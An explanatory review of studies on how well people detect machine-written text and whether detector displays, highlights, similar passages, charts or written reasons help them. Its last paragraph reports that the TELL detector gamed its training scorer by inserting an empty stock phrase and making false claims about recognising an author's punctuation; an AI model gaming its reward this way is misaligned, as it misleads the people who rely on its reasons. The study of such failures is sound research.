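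Separating these influences would require randomly assigning readers to at least two groups, giving both the tutorial, and showing the colours to only one. No published study appears to have repeated the GLTR experiment this way, or to have repeated the original version with text from current models. Koike and colleagues later used GLTR's measurements with human participants, but asked them to check a detector's verdicts. The 18-point gain has therefore been shown only for text from GPT-2 and Heliograf. Jawahar and colleagues warned in 2020 that the tool might become less effective once machine text lost its statistical anomalies.

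### Unaided readers since GPT-2

Without the colours, today's readers identify machine text about as well as the students of 2019 did. Several recent studies have found that intelligent people with relevant expertise can barely identify machine text, or can't do it at all.

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, asked eight urologists to judge whether 60 abstracts were written by humans or AI. Each of 15 published studies had its original human abstract and new ones by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, mistaking the other 37.6% of human abstracts for AI. An "AI" verdict was therefore only 1.3 times as likely for an AI abstract as for a human one, which makes it weak evidence of AI authorship. Claude's abstracts were the hardest to identify, at 40.0%. Confident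 answers were no more likely to be correct, and the urologists agreed with each other about as often as expected by chance. Hack and colleagues also cite a similar study in otolaryngology, where overall accuracy was 44.7%.

In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five specialists in healthcare simulation to sort article introductions into five categories, from entirely human to entirely AI-generated, with three degrees of mixture in between. The specialists were right 19% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They called 13 of the 30 human introductions entirely AI-generated but only 3 of the 30 that really were, though these numbers are small.

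In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 403 adults from the Japanese general public, who also did poorly at identifying machine-written comments on public policy. They mistook text from OpenAI's o1 for human writing more often than text from the older GPT-4o, and were more confident when judging o1's text. Each person judged seven machine texts and only one human text, so the survey provides little evidence about how often people mistake human writing for AI text.

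The same researchers trained a classifier on how often comments of this kind used particular function words, phrase patterns and pairs of word types, and it was right 99.8% of the time. The texts therefore contained strong evidence of authorship that people couldn't see while reading. This is the best argument for some kind of display, although GLTR's colours wouldn't show these measurements of grammar and style.

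Unaided readers did better in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*. They correctly judged the authorship of 76% of the answers to open-ended survey questions, while the detectors in the study did no better than chance. Longer answers were harder to judge. Each additional word reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 6.1%, so ten more words nearly halved them. A probability display needs a long text to provide enough evidence, so it would have helped least with the short answers, which these readers judged best.

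A reader may also see a difference between texts when the question has no right answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 people which of two opinion pieces a human had written, without telling them that the writers of both had used a chatbot. Most of the submitted text matched the chatbot's output almost word for word. The judges still chose, 54% of the time, the pieces by writers who had been warned about AI detection. Tabach's statistical test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern only 41 texts, so a few unusual pieces could have produced the difference.

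### People who use chatbots to write

The best unaided results come from a small group of professional writers and editors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 English non-fiction articles from eight American publications and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, half of them human-written and half generated. For each one, they marked the passages that influenced them, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They received no feedback and spent roughly five to eight minutes on each article.

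Four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing judged the first batch. They correctly identified 57% of the AI-written articles and mislabelled 52% of the human-written ones as AI, yet their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. Five readers who regularly used chatbots for writing or editing identified 93% of the AI-written articles and mislabelled 3% of the human-written ones, with an average confidence of 4.4. Over all five batches, the majority vote of these five experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

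Russell and colleagues selected the experts partly for their accuracy, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use makes people good at this. One expert came from an initial group of five readers. To find the others, the researchers gave five especially difficult articles to ten more people who often used chatbots and had a background in writing or editing. Five people passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full first batch. Six of the ten therefore didn't qualify, though some of them might have done well on easier articles. The experts' scores on the first batch are also biased upward, because those scores were a condition of joining the group.

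In the other four batches, which are a fairer test, an individual expert on average identified 86% of the machine articles and mislabelled 6% of the human ones as machine-written. This is still far better than the doctors and the lay readers did. The averages below also compare the experts with Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which correct token probabilities for context.

| Source of the machine articles | Average expert | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
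|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 57% | 60% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 87% | 73% |
| o1-pro, told how to avoid detection | 74% | 23% | 7% |

Paraphrasing caused both detectors to miss many AI-written articles but had no effect on the experts. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts used and told it to avoid them. Four of the five experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles. The fifth, who had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none.

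The experts relied most on vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure. They recognised words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and habits like grouping examples in threes. One expert looked for invented names, which was useful because 63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah. They sometimes mistook human writing for AI writing, typically when a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

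The inexperienced readers made broader mistakes. They took any fancy or uncommon word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI, and so accused many human writers of using it. They also believed that people write more grammatically than machines, but the human articles contained more errors.

### Learning from feedback

Milička and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers can unlearn such mistakes. They took Czech texts of many kinds, had GPT-4o continue the first 500 words of each, and paired about 100 words of its continuation with about 100 words of the original. They asked 254 native speakers to pick the human text in each of 17 pairs. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after every pair.

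The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the group without it. The feedback group also kept improving, with its odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% with each further pair. The researchers assigned people at random and gave both groups the same number of pairs, so feedback is a much more secure explanation for the difference than the colours are for the result of the GLTR experiment. However, Milička and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Jakesch and others also gave immediate feedback and found no improvement.

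Average confidence was almost the same in both groups. People with feedback were usually right when they felt confident, but people without it did worse the more confident they were, and at the top of the seven-point scale they were right less than half of the time. The study's preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), describes one cause of the misplaced confidence. Participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption without removing it.

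Participants' accuracy did not depend on how often they used AI, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But the Czech question covered any use of language models, while Russell's experts worked with machine prose as writers and editors. One of Russell's four inexperienced readers also used chatbots daily, but not for writing. The experts also judged whole articles instead of 100 words, and had passed a test. Together, the studies suggest that accuracy comes from close attention to machine prose more than from time spent with a chatbot.

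### What the colours could add for different readers

A display can help most when readers' unaided accuracy is near chance, and it could correct some specific mistakes. Russell's inexperienced readers took uncommon words as signs of AI, whereas red and purple words in GLTR suggest a human author. The display might also help people who assume that a readable text was written by a human, since such a text will often be mostly green.

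Such readers, though, would get nearly all of their useful information from the display. In the earlier example, 90% of machine texts and 10% of human texts were mostly green, so if half of all texts came from machines, a mostly green text was 90% likely to be one of them. If a reader as accurate as the urologists independently judges the text to be AI, the probability rises only to 92%. The reader is in effect repeating the result of a crude detector, including its errors about second-language writers and standard prose.

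Misleading colours can do more harm to an expert's judgement. An expert who catches 86% of machine articles and wrongly accuses 6% of human ones is about 14 times as likely to flag a machine article as a human one. Under the same assumptions, a text this expert flags is 93% likely to be AI. If the display then shows a lot of red, and the expert trusts the colours as much as the 90% and 10% figures would justify, the probability falls to 61%. But the text may come from a chatbot instructed to avoid detection, and such texts may look no greener than human ones. In that case the colours provide no evidence, and the expert should have stayed at 93%.

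The colours can also hide the experts' best clues. A scoring model often gives a low probability to "testament" or a particular first name, so the display colours it yellow or red, even though an expert knows that chatbots overuse it. Word probabilities might still help an expert judge an unedited chatbot text, since Fast-DetectGPT detected more of the unedited machine articles in Russell's study than the average expert did. However, the expert would have to know that the text was unedited.

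People who can practise with feedback may gain the most from the colours, because feedback could teach them how much green is normal for a certain kind of writing, which the display doesn't show. GPT-4o wrote the Czech texts at a temperature of 0, so it chose the most probable token nearly every time. Such text should look unusually green if the scoring model is good at Czech, yet people without feedback could hardly identify it. Colours and feedback together might have raised accuracy well above 65%, but nobody seems to have tried combining them.

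Any such training would work only for the generators and writers it covered, since the normal amount of green varies with a generator's sampling settings and is different for second-language students. Outside experiments, readers seldom find out for certain who wrote a text, so a teacher who has learned to read the colours wrongly may never discover the mistake.

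## Highlights that explain a classifier's verdict

A detector turns its measurements into a verdict, so readers don't have to decide how much green is normal. Attribution highlights mark the words that most influenced the verdict, which could help readers decide whether to believe it. But in the first systematic test on detectors of machine text, no kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the detector's verdicts, and the kind they rated most useful made their predictions worse. In an older experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlights raised accuracy, but so did highlights on random words.

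### How LIME, SHAP and Anchor explain one text

All three methods work by altering the text and checking how the detector's output changes, so they need no access to its inner workings. Suppose a detector gives a text a machine score of 0.9, and only the words "delve" and "crucial" affect the score. The score falls to 0.5 without "crucial", to 0.4 without "delve" and to 0.2 without both words.

LIME makes many copies of the text with different words hidden, then fits a simple formula to the detector's scores:

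score ≈ b + w₁ × delve + w₂ × crucial

Each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is hidden. If all four versions of the text carry equal weight, the best fit is b = 0.15, w₁ = 0.40 and w₂ = 0.30. The words' importance scores are w₁ and w₂. The formula gives the full text 0.85 instead of 0.9 because a sum can't represent the extra effect of the two words appearing together. A real text has too many versions to try them all, so LIME uses a random sample. Schoenegger and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per text for two of their detectors and 500 for a slower one. The reader sees the ten words with the largest scores, in blue if they raise the detector's confidence in its verdict and in orange if they lower it. Darker shades mean stronger effects.

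SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. It credits each word with the average amount the word adds to the detector's score when put back into the text, taken over the different combinations of words that could already be there. In the example, "delve" adds 0.3 if it is put back first and 0.5 if it is put back after "crucial", so it gets 0.4. The same calculation gives "crucial" 0.3, and the two add up to exactly the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. LIME and SHAP agree here because the example is so small. On longer texts each needs its own shortcut, and their scores differ. The version of SHAP in Schoenegger's study arranges the words in a tree and divides the credit between branches before dividing it within them. The reader sees a score for every word, in pink if the word raises the detector's confidence and in blue if it lowers it, so blue has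 opposite meanings in the standard LIME and SHAP displays.

Anchor produces a rule instead of scores. It keeps a small set of words fixed, has a language model replace some of the others, and counts how often the detector repeats its verdict. The set is a valid rule if the verdict repeats at least 75% of the time, a threshold the researchers set. Anchor gives priority to valid rules that apply to more of the altered texts. The reader sees the words in the rule, the percentage of altered texts containing them that got the same verdict, and a few of those texts. Clicking on a word updates the rule and its percentage.

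LIME and SHAP measure a word's importance by altering the text, which is a questionable way to study this kind of detector. A missing word can be a sign of a human writer, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that replacing words at random made texts look more human to their detectors. Some of the importance that LIME or SHAP assigns to a word may therefore reflect how the detector scores a damaged sentence.

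### Predicting the detector

The study used three detectors and 305 short answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Two of the detectors were versions of the language model RoBERTa, trained further to classify texts. The version trained on similar ChatGPT answers was right 99% of the time, and an older one trained on GPT-2 output was right 92% of the time. The third detector, a simplified version of DetectGPT, was right 74% of the time.

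Each of the 36 computer science students worked with one detector and one explanation method, in four phases:

1. They studied the detector's verdicts on 18 texts.
2. They predicted its verdicts on 18 other texts.
3. They saw the first 18 texts again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the verdicts on the second 18 texts again.

The researchers matched each text in the first set with one in the second that had a similar explanation, so that students could apply what they learned from the first set to the second. After each explanation, the students rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column shows their average agreement that the explanation would help them predict the detector's behaviour.

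| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after | p | "Will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.55 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.00 | 2.51 |

With LIME, accuracy fell 13% relative to its earlier level. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance. Yet students rated LIME highest on all three statements, including whether they understood why the detector made its decision (3.60, against 3.06 for SHAP and 2.57 for Anchor).

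These percentages come from 12 students and 216 predictions per method. The LIME group went from 160 correct predictions to 139, the SHAP group from 163 to 168, and the Anchor group from 150 to 151. The significance test treats all 216 predictions as independent, although they come from 12 students judging the same few texts, so p = 0.006 overstates the evidence against LIME. Still, accuracy with LIME fell for all three detectors, by 7 to 11 points.

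No group went through the four phases without explanations, so the effect of seeing the texts twice is unknown. If repetition helps, it could account for all of the gain with SHAP and Anchor, and it would mean that LIME did more harm than the figures show. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because every group saw its texts twice.

Predicting a detector's verdict is a different task from judging authorship, but the two are nearly the same for the detector that was right 99% of the time. Accuracy at predicting its verdicts went from 75% to 68% with LIME and from 78% to 85% with SHAP, but each figure comes from four students, and neither change was significant.

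### Whether the highlighted words mattered

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested the explanations without human participants. For one test, called the pointing game, they built documents by mixing sentences from human and machine texts, and had the detectors classify them. If the verdict is "machine", the word with the highest importance score should come from a machine-written sentence. SHAP's top word came from the right source 69% of the time and LIME's 55% of the time. Random scores achieved 57%, so LIME did no better than chance. (Anchor, which has no single top word, scored 59% on average over the words in its rules.)

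LIME did worst with the older GPT-2 detector, where its top word came from the right source only 40% of the time, significantly less often than a randomly chosen word. The four students who saw LIME's explanations of this detector gave them the highest ratings of any group in the study, averaging 4.00 for understanding its decisions. Their accuracy then fell from 68% to 57%, the largest drop in the study. This was only one small group, but these students were confident about explanations that were nearly meaningless.

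LIME is also unstable. The researchers ran each method five times on the same text and measured how well the results agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.14, Anchor 0.16 and SHAP 0.70. SHAP's agreement was perfect for the two detectors that always give the same output for the same text. If a university used LIME's highlights as evidence against a student, a second run could highlight largely different words for the same verdict.

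In a further test, LIME did slightly better than SHAP at first, because deleting its highest-ranked words reduced the detectors' accuracy faster. But after ten deletions, accuracy had changed by 47% with LIME's words, 50% with SHAP's and 51% with words chosen at random. In texts of 50 to 150 words, deleting almost any ten words was enough to disrupt the detectors.

The researchers suspect that LIME may be popular, and may also produce poor results, partly because it shows only ten words, while SHAP scores every word. Their study couldn't test this. They advise against building these explanations into detectors for untrained users.

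### Heatmaps on hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports the nearest large experiment in which people judged the texts themselves. Paid online workers were asked whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People had written all the reviews, so this wasn't a test of AI detection. The fake ones came from workers who had imagined a stay at a Chicago hotel. But the task resembles AI detection in that unaided people's accuracy was close to chance, while a classifier was right 87% of the time.

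The classifier added up a fixed weight for each word, so the highlights could show its actual weights instead of estimates like LIME's. A separate group of 80 people received each kind of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

| Help given | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap | 72.5% |
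| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap coloured the ten words with the largest weights in blue, using darker shades for larger weights. Other groups didn't see the verdict, only a heatmap, plain highlights or similar reviews. In these groups, the heatmap and the highlights improved accuracy slightly but significantly, and the similar reviews did not. The colours didn't show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", so people had to work that out from three practice reviews. One participant noticed that a fake practice review used "My" and "I" many times, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

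Adding a heatmap to the verdict raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but most of the benefit apparently didn't depend on which words were coloured. Lai and Tan also gave one group a heatmap that coloured ten words at random. These people agreed with the classifier 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the real heatmap, and both figures were significantly higher than for the verdict alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and estimated that the real heatmap improved accuracy by 10 points over the verdict alone and the random one by 7, though these estimates are imprecise (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10).

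The published figures also make it possible to calculate how well people recognised the classifier's mistakes. Let a be the share of correct verdicts that people with the real heatmap accepted, and b the share of wrong ones. Their overall agreement with the classifier and their accuracy were then

0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787

0.87a + 0.13(1 − b) = 0.725

By this calculation, people accepted about 79% of the correct verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell which verdicts were right. The heatmap raised accuracy because it made people follow a classifier that was usually right. If the classifier had been wrong half the time, the same acceptance rates would have made them right only about 53% of the time.

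Telling people the classifier's accuracy worked at least as well as showing them a heatmap. People who were told the accuracy did accept correct verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), another reanalysis, found that the stated accuracy helped people more than the heatmap did to recognize which reviews the classifier would judge better than they would. But in a separate test, Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which would make it useless, and these people still trusted its verdicts more than people who saw no figure. The extra trust disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant being correct 5 times out of 10.

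### Teaching people what the highlights mean

Highlights might work better if people were trained to use them. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, by Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), the classifier treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. This is puzzling without an explanation, which is probably that people who invent a stay mention the city, while real guests mention particular places. The researchers tested tutorials in three experiments with 480 people each.

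In the first experiment, some people read rules about fake reviews, for example that they contain more superlatives and fewer details about the room. Others studied ten reviews with highlights and the correct answers. After a tutorial, people working without further help were right about 60% of the time. Only two of the five tutorials, the one with the written rules and the one with ten random examples, were significantly better than no training. A third tutorial combined the rules with carefully chosen examples. About 90% of participants found it useful, but its benefit over no training was not statistically significant.

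The second experiment gave everyone this combined tutorial and varied the help they got with each review. Highlights in a single colour still brought no significant improvement. Highlights in green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for words associated with fake ones raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's verdict to them brought no significant further gain, probably because two-coloured highlights already nearly reveal it. The classifier adds up word weights, so a review with a lot of dark red is probably one that it labels fake. The standard LIME and SHAP displays also use two colours, so a reader can infer the detector's verdict from them without understanding anything about the text.

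The third experiment compared highlights from two classifiers. BERT, a much more complex model, classified about 91% of the reviews correctly, and the simple classifier about 86%. Yet people judged reviews more accurately with the simple classifier's highlights than with LIME's highlights for BERT. Detectors built on large neural networks are more like BERT than like a list of word weights, so the hotel results may overstate how much highlights from such detectors could help people.

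Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why training achieved so little. All 12 who studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words were marked, and made up their own reasons to remember them. Some memorised the words instead. One student thought nobody would take the time to write a genuine review longer than five lines.

### Later tests on the same reviews

These experiments are six and seven years old, but other researchers have returned to the same task. The study most similar to Schoenegger's forward simulation came before it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had 173 people predict whether a classifier would call a hotel review fake. Participants could learn about the classifier by editing the practice reviews and watching its output change as they typed, which Schoenegger's students could not do. They still predicted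 BERT's verdicts correctly only 57% of the time without explanations and 56% of the time with LIME. None of the other kinds of highlight helped significantly either. Together, the two studies are good evidence that LIME's highlights don't teach people to predict a classifier. Only Schoenegger's small experiment suggests that the highlights make people worse at it.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) found that people relied too little on AI advice. Its 234 participants judged each review, then saw the verdict of a system that was right 80% of the time, with LIME highlights, and could change their answer. Their final answers were only 64% accurate on average. They believed the system was right on about 58% of reviews and thought they did better themselves. Some participants practised on reviews where they learned whether the advice was correct and which highlighted words were misleading, but their accuracy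 then fell slightly, from 67% to 63%. Everyone saw highlights, so the study can't show whether highlights made people more or less willing to take the advice. The difference from Lai and Tan's results may have come from asking people to commit to an answer first.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports a more favourable result. Its experiment was modelled on the tutorial study, and people were better at judging whether reviews were fake after a tutorial and with explanations beside the text. But they answered the same ten questions before and after, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

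People also struggle to tell good AI advice from bad on tasks other than judging hotel reviews. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, including Lai and Tan's, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. It proposed that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when the two disagree. This method beat showing people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on hotel reviews, where unaided people were guessing, so a second person's opinion added little. Many readers are just as poor at recognising machine text, so asking a colleague may not correct the errors caused by a misleading display either.

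### Why useful-looking explanations can fail

In Schoenegger's study, students rated the explanations before they were tested and never learned whether their predictions were right. A plausible highlight could therefore make them feel they understood, and nothing would correct that feeling. This can happen easily. In Lai's interviews, people invented reasons for words they found baffling. Similarly, a reader who sees "crucial" marked in a suspected essay can think of a reason a machine would write it, whether or not the word affected the detector.

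Perceived usefulness and accuracy don't always conflict. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who said the hints were useful were also more accurate in five of the eight groups that received help, and the difference was significant in three. But people who find hints useful probably also follow them, and all three of those groups saw an accurate classifier's verdicts. If the classifier had been poor, the people who found the hints useful might have been the least accurate.

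Studies that measure only what people like can't be used to distinguish these cases. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared word highlights with written reasons for calling a product review fake. They strongly preferred the written reasons on all six scales, including trust and help with decisions. Their ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), which suggests the scales mostly measured a general liking. The study didn't test whether either format helped people identify fake reviews.

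It also didn't test whether the written reasons matched how a classifier works. A language model wrote them from a list of clues that people had mentioned in interviews, under instructions to make the explanation "convincing" and "trustworthy". Such reasons could be popular because they repeat what readers already believe. Participants often found the highlights arbitrary by comparison, but an accurate account of a classifier may well look arbitrary if the classifier relies on words like "Chicago".

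### A use for developers

Highlights may be much more valuable to people who build detectors. Attribution highlights are meant to show what a detector responds to, which is what a developer wants to know, while a teacher wants to know who wrote an essay. The developer can also look for patterns across thousands of texts and test a suspicion by changing a word and rerunning the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues recommend SHAP for this kind of inspection, but its top word came from the wrong source in nearly a third of their mixed documents, so a developer would still need to check its results.

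A classifier that has learned to treat the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review may misjudge reviews of a New York hotel that mention Chicago only as a comparison. A user who sees the word highlighted learns little about the review, but a developer learns that the classifier may fail outside its training data. Few studies have used explanations in this way, though *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) argues that researchers should, to find out whether detectors recognise authorship or only the style of one collection of texts.

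Arora and colleagues found direct evidence that explanations can teach people about a classifier, provided they describe its general behavior. They gave one group highlights and a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each verdict, taken from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. This did not improve the group's predictions of BERT's verdicts. But when they edited new reviews without the highlights, they reversed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations. LIME's highlights did not have this benefit. A list like this could help developers find and repair a detector's weak points, but it could also help students get machine-written essays past the detector.

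## Similar passages, feature charts and written reasons

Highlighting shows which words influenced a detector, but readers still have to work out why a word like "crucial" would suggest that AI wrote the text. Researchers have tried to help by providing similar passages from other texts, charts comparing the text with normal writing, and reasons in plain English. Only two small experiments, one with similar passages and one with charts, measured what people decided using any of this evidence. Language models did most of the grading of the written reasons.

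### How ExaGPT finds similar passages

Koike and colleagues start from the idea that people judge where a text came from by asking which source it most resembles, as they do when checking for plagiarism. Their detector, ExaGPT, compares a text with a reference collection of 2,000 human texts and 2,000 machine texts of the same kind:

1. It takes every run of 1 to 20 tokens in the text and finds the ten most similar runs in the collection. BERT turns each run into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning, so a match doesn't have to use the same words.
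2. For each run, it records the length, the average similarity of the ten matches, and the share of them that came from machine texts.
3. It divides the text into spans that don't overlap, choosing the division with the best average score for length and similarity.
4. It averages the machine shares of the chosen spans, and its verdict is "machine" if the average exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose a text is split into four spans with ten matches each, and 9, 7, 5 and 3 of those matches come from machine texts. The average share is 0.6, which is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is "machine". The reader sees the first two spans in blue, the third in green because its matches are evenly split, and the last in red. Pointing at a span shows its ten matches, each with its source and similarity. One span in the paper comes from a plot summary, "The novel tells the story of a young Jewish slave". Nearly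 all of its matches are from machine texts, including one about a book that "tells the story of three orphaned sisters".

Unlike token probabilities, this evidence reflects how often people write a phrase. GLTR colours a predictable phrase green whether or not people write it as often as machines do. ExaGPT's collection holds equal numbers of human and machine texts, so the mix of sources among a phrase's closest matches gives a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. A cliché that people and machines use equally often should bring up about five matches from each.

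The display also shows how long each span is and how closely it matches, but the final average behind the verdict gives every span equal weight, whether it has two tokens or 19. Koike and colleagues found that correct verdicts tended to have more long spans with close matches than wrong verdicts. A reader who discounts short spans and loose matches could therefore catch some of the detector's mistakes.

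However, the reference collection has to suit the text. For how-to articles by GPT-4, the AUC was 0.99 with a collection of similar articles, 0.93 with a mix of four kinds of text, and only 0.54 with a collection drawn from Wikipedia. If the human texts include nothing by second-language writers, a student's plain sentences could match mostly machine texts, and the ten examples on screen would make a false accusation look well supported.

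### Checking verdicts with four kinds of evidence

Koike and colleagues compared ExaGPT's evidence with that of three other detectors. Four people with a background in language processing, two students and two researchers, each saw 24 verdicts from every detector and judged whether each verdict was correct. Half the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The machine texts came from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Dolly-v2, an open model from 2023.

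| Evidence shown | Correct judgements | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar passages (ExaGPT) | 59 of 96 | 61.5% | 52–71% |
| GLTR colours | 55 of 96 | 57.3% | 47–67% |
| Overlaps with regenerated text (DNA-GPT) | 51 of 96 | 53.1% | 43–63% |
| SHAP highlights on RoBERTa | 46 of 96 | 47.9% | 38–58% |

The intervals are calculated from the published percentages. With 96 answers, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/96), or 10 points either way. Only the result for similar passages is above chance by more than this margin, and only just. Similar passages beat the GLTR colours by four answers, a difference of 4 points with a margin of 14. Even the largest gap, 13.5 points between similar passages and SHAP, is slightly smaller than its margin. These calculations treat the answers as independent, but they came from only four people, so the real uncertainty is greater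 and the ranking is only suggestive.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, either. The wrong verdicts had to come from each detector's own mistakes, so people judged different texts with each display, and some detectors' mistakes may be easier to spot. The colours also conflicted. Red marked human-like passages in ExaGPT and hinted at a human in GLTR, but it marked evidence for a machine in the SHAP display. DNA-GPT cuts a text short, has a language model write new endings, and highlights the phrases that the endings share with the original. In the paper's example of the DNA-GPT display, words appear as stems such as "automot" and "experi", which must have made the text harder to read.

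In the GLTR comparison, people saw the original online demo, with its rank colours and pop-up list of predictions, according to the paper's appendix. The verdict came from a separate classifier trained on GLTR's measurements. This is the closest anyone has come to testing GLTR's colours on text from ChatGPT or a later model. The result is compatible with the colours giving no help or a gain of up to 17 points.

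Even if the 61.5% for similar passages is accurate, readers shouldn't overrule a good detector on this evidence alone. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of texts, and readers recognise 61.5% of its correct verdicts and 61.5% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 verdicts, they would catch 31 of the 50 mistakes but also reject 366 of the 950 correct verdicts. If they reversed every verdict they doubted, accuracy would fall from 95% to 61.5%. Readers would do less harm if they treated the evidence as a reason to look further into a case.

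### Charts of a text's features

A reader of GLTR's colours doesn't know how much green is normal. *Towards an Understanding and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Artificial Scientific Text Detection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addressed a similar problem for other measurements. It describes a tool that measures features of a scientific abstract, such as readability, punctuation and how closely its sentences relate to one another. For each feature, a chart shows the range of values in human and machine texts among the 500 texts in a classifier's training data that are most similar to the abstract. A line marks the abstract's own value. A separate bar shows how much the feature influenced the classifier's verdict, as estimated by SHAP. For some features, the user can click on part of the chart to highlight the relevant words.

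The user first labels a batch of abstracts without help. The tool then runs four classifiers and ranks them by how often they agree with the user:

match = (1 − w) × agreement on this batch + w × agreement on earlier batches

The user sets w. This ranking helps if the user is usually right, because each classifier was good only at the kind of text it was trained on. One trained on GPT-2 abstracts was 99% accurate on similar abstracts but only 53% accurate on ChatGPT's. But if the user makes systematic mistakes, the classifier that most closely shares those mistakes will be ranked first.

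Weng and colleagues tested the tool with 12 visualisation researchers. Each researcher judged 60 abstracts in each of three conditions: with the text alone, with only the outputs of the four classifiers, and with the full tool. The order of the conditions varied. Each set of 60 contained 15 abstracts written by humans and 15 each from GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Accuracy was on average 7% higher with the full tool than with the text alone, and ten of the 12 researchers improved. If the other two did worse, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the benefit is probably real. The researchers also finished 13% faster and were 13% more confident. Classifier outputs alone gave significantly worse results than the full tool or the text alone. Without the text, most participants took a majority vote of the outputs or picked one at random.

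However, nobody used the full tool without its charts, so the gain could have come from the classifiers' verdicts. The participants had also helped design the tool and already knew how it worked. Three-quarters of the abstracts were machine-written, so participants who became more suspicious could have improved their accuracy while wrongly accusing more human authors. The paper gives overall accuracy but no false positive rate.

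Weng and colleagues found in interviews that participants tended to look for explanations that supported their first judgement, even when the tool showed that the features involved had little influence on its verdict. One said they did this to "feel more confident". A tool with dozens of measurements will nearly always have a few that support the user's judgement, so the extra confidence may have come partly from choosing which charts to believe.

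### Written reasons and who graded them

In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) imagine a professor who accuses a student because a detector showed "95% AI", and then can't explain the accusation at a hearing. Their detector, TELL, is a language model trained to mark passages that suggest a human or machine author, write a reason for each, and score how credible that reason is. It also gives an overall verdict. On the researchers' own benchmark, TELL caught 64% of machine texts at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of human ones.

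To assess the reasons, Creo and Ranganath used 200 of the articles that Russell and colleagues had given to five experts. TELL wrote one explanation for each article. Creo and Ranganath used GPT-OSS 120B, the model underlying TELL, to rewrite the experts' comments in TELL's style, so that the judges wouldn't just prefer polished prose. Five language models, including GPT-OSS 120B, then ranked TELL's explanation and the five experts' comments from most to least convincing. TELL's explanation beat an expert's comment in 72% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 68% to 76%).

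The judges were given only the article and the explanations, so this result measures how convincing TELL's reasons are to other language models. An explanation could win even if it supported the wrong verdict. Creo and Ranganath did not have people compare the explanations or use them to make decisions, citing a lack of funds.

Training a system to give convincing reasons can also teach it to give empty or false ones, as happened with TELL. During training, another language model scored the credibility of each reason. TELL began adding "this is a very common strong AI sign" to its reasons, which raised its scores without adding any information. It also generated false statements that it recognised an author's punctuation from other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the scoring model's instructions to discourage such claims, but this relied on people noticing them.

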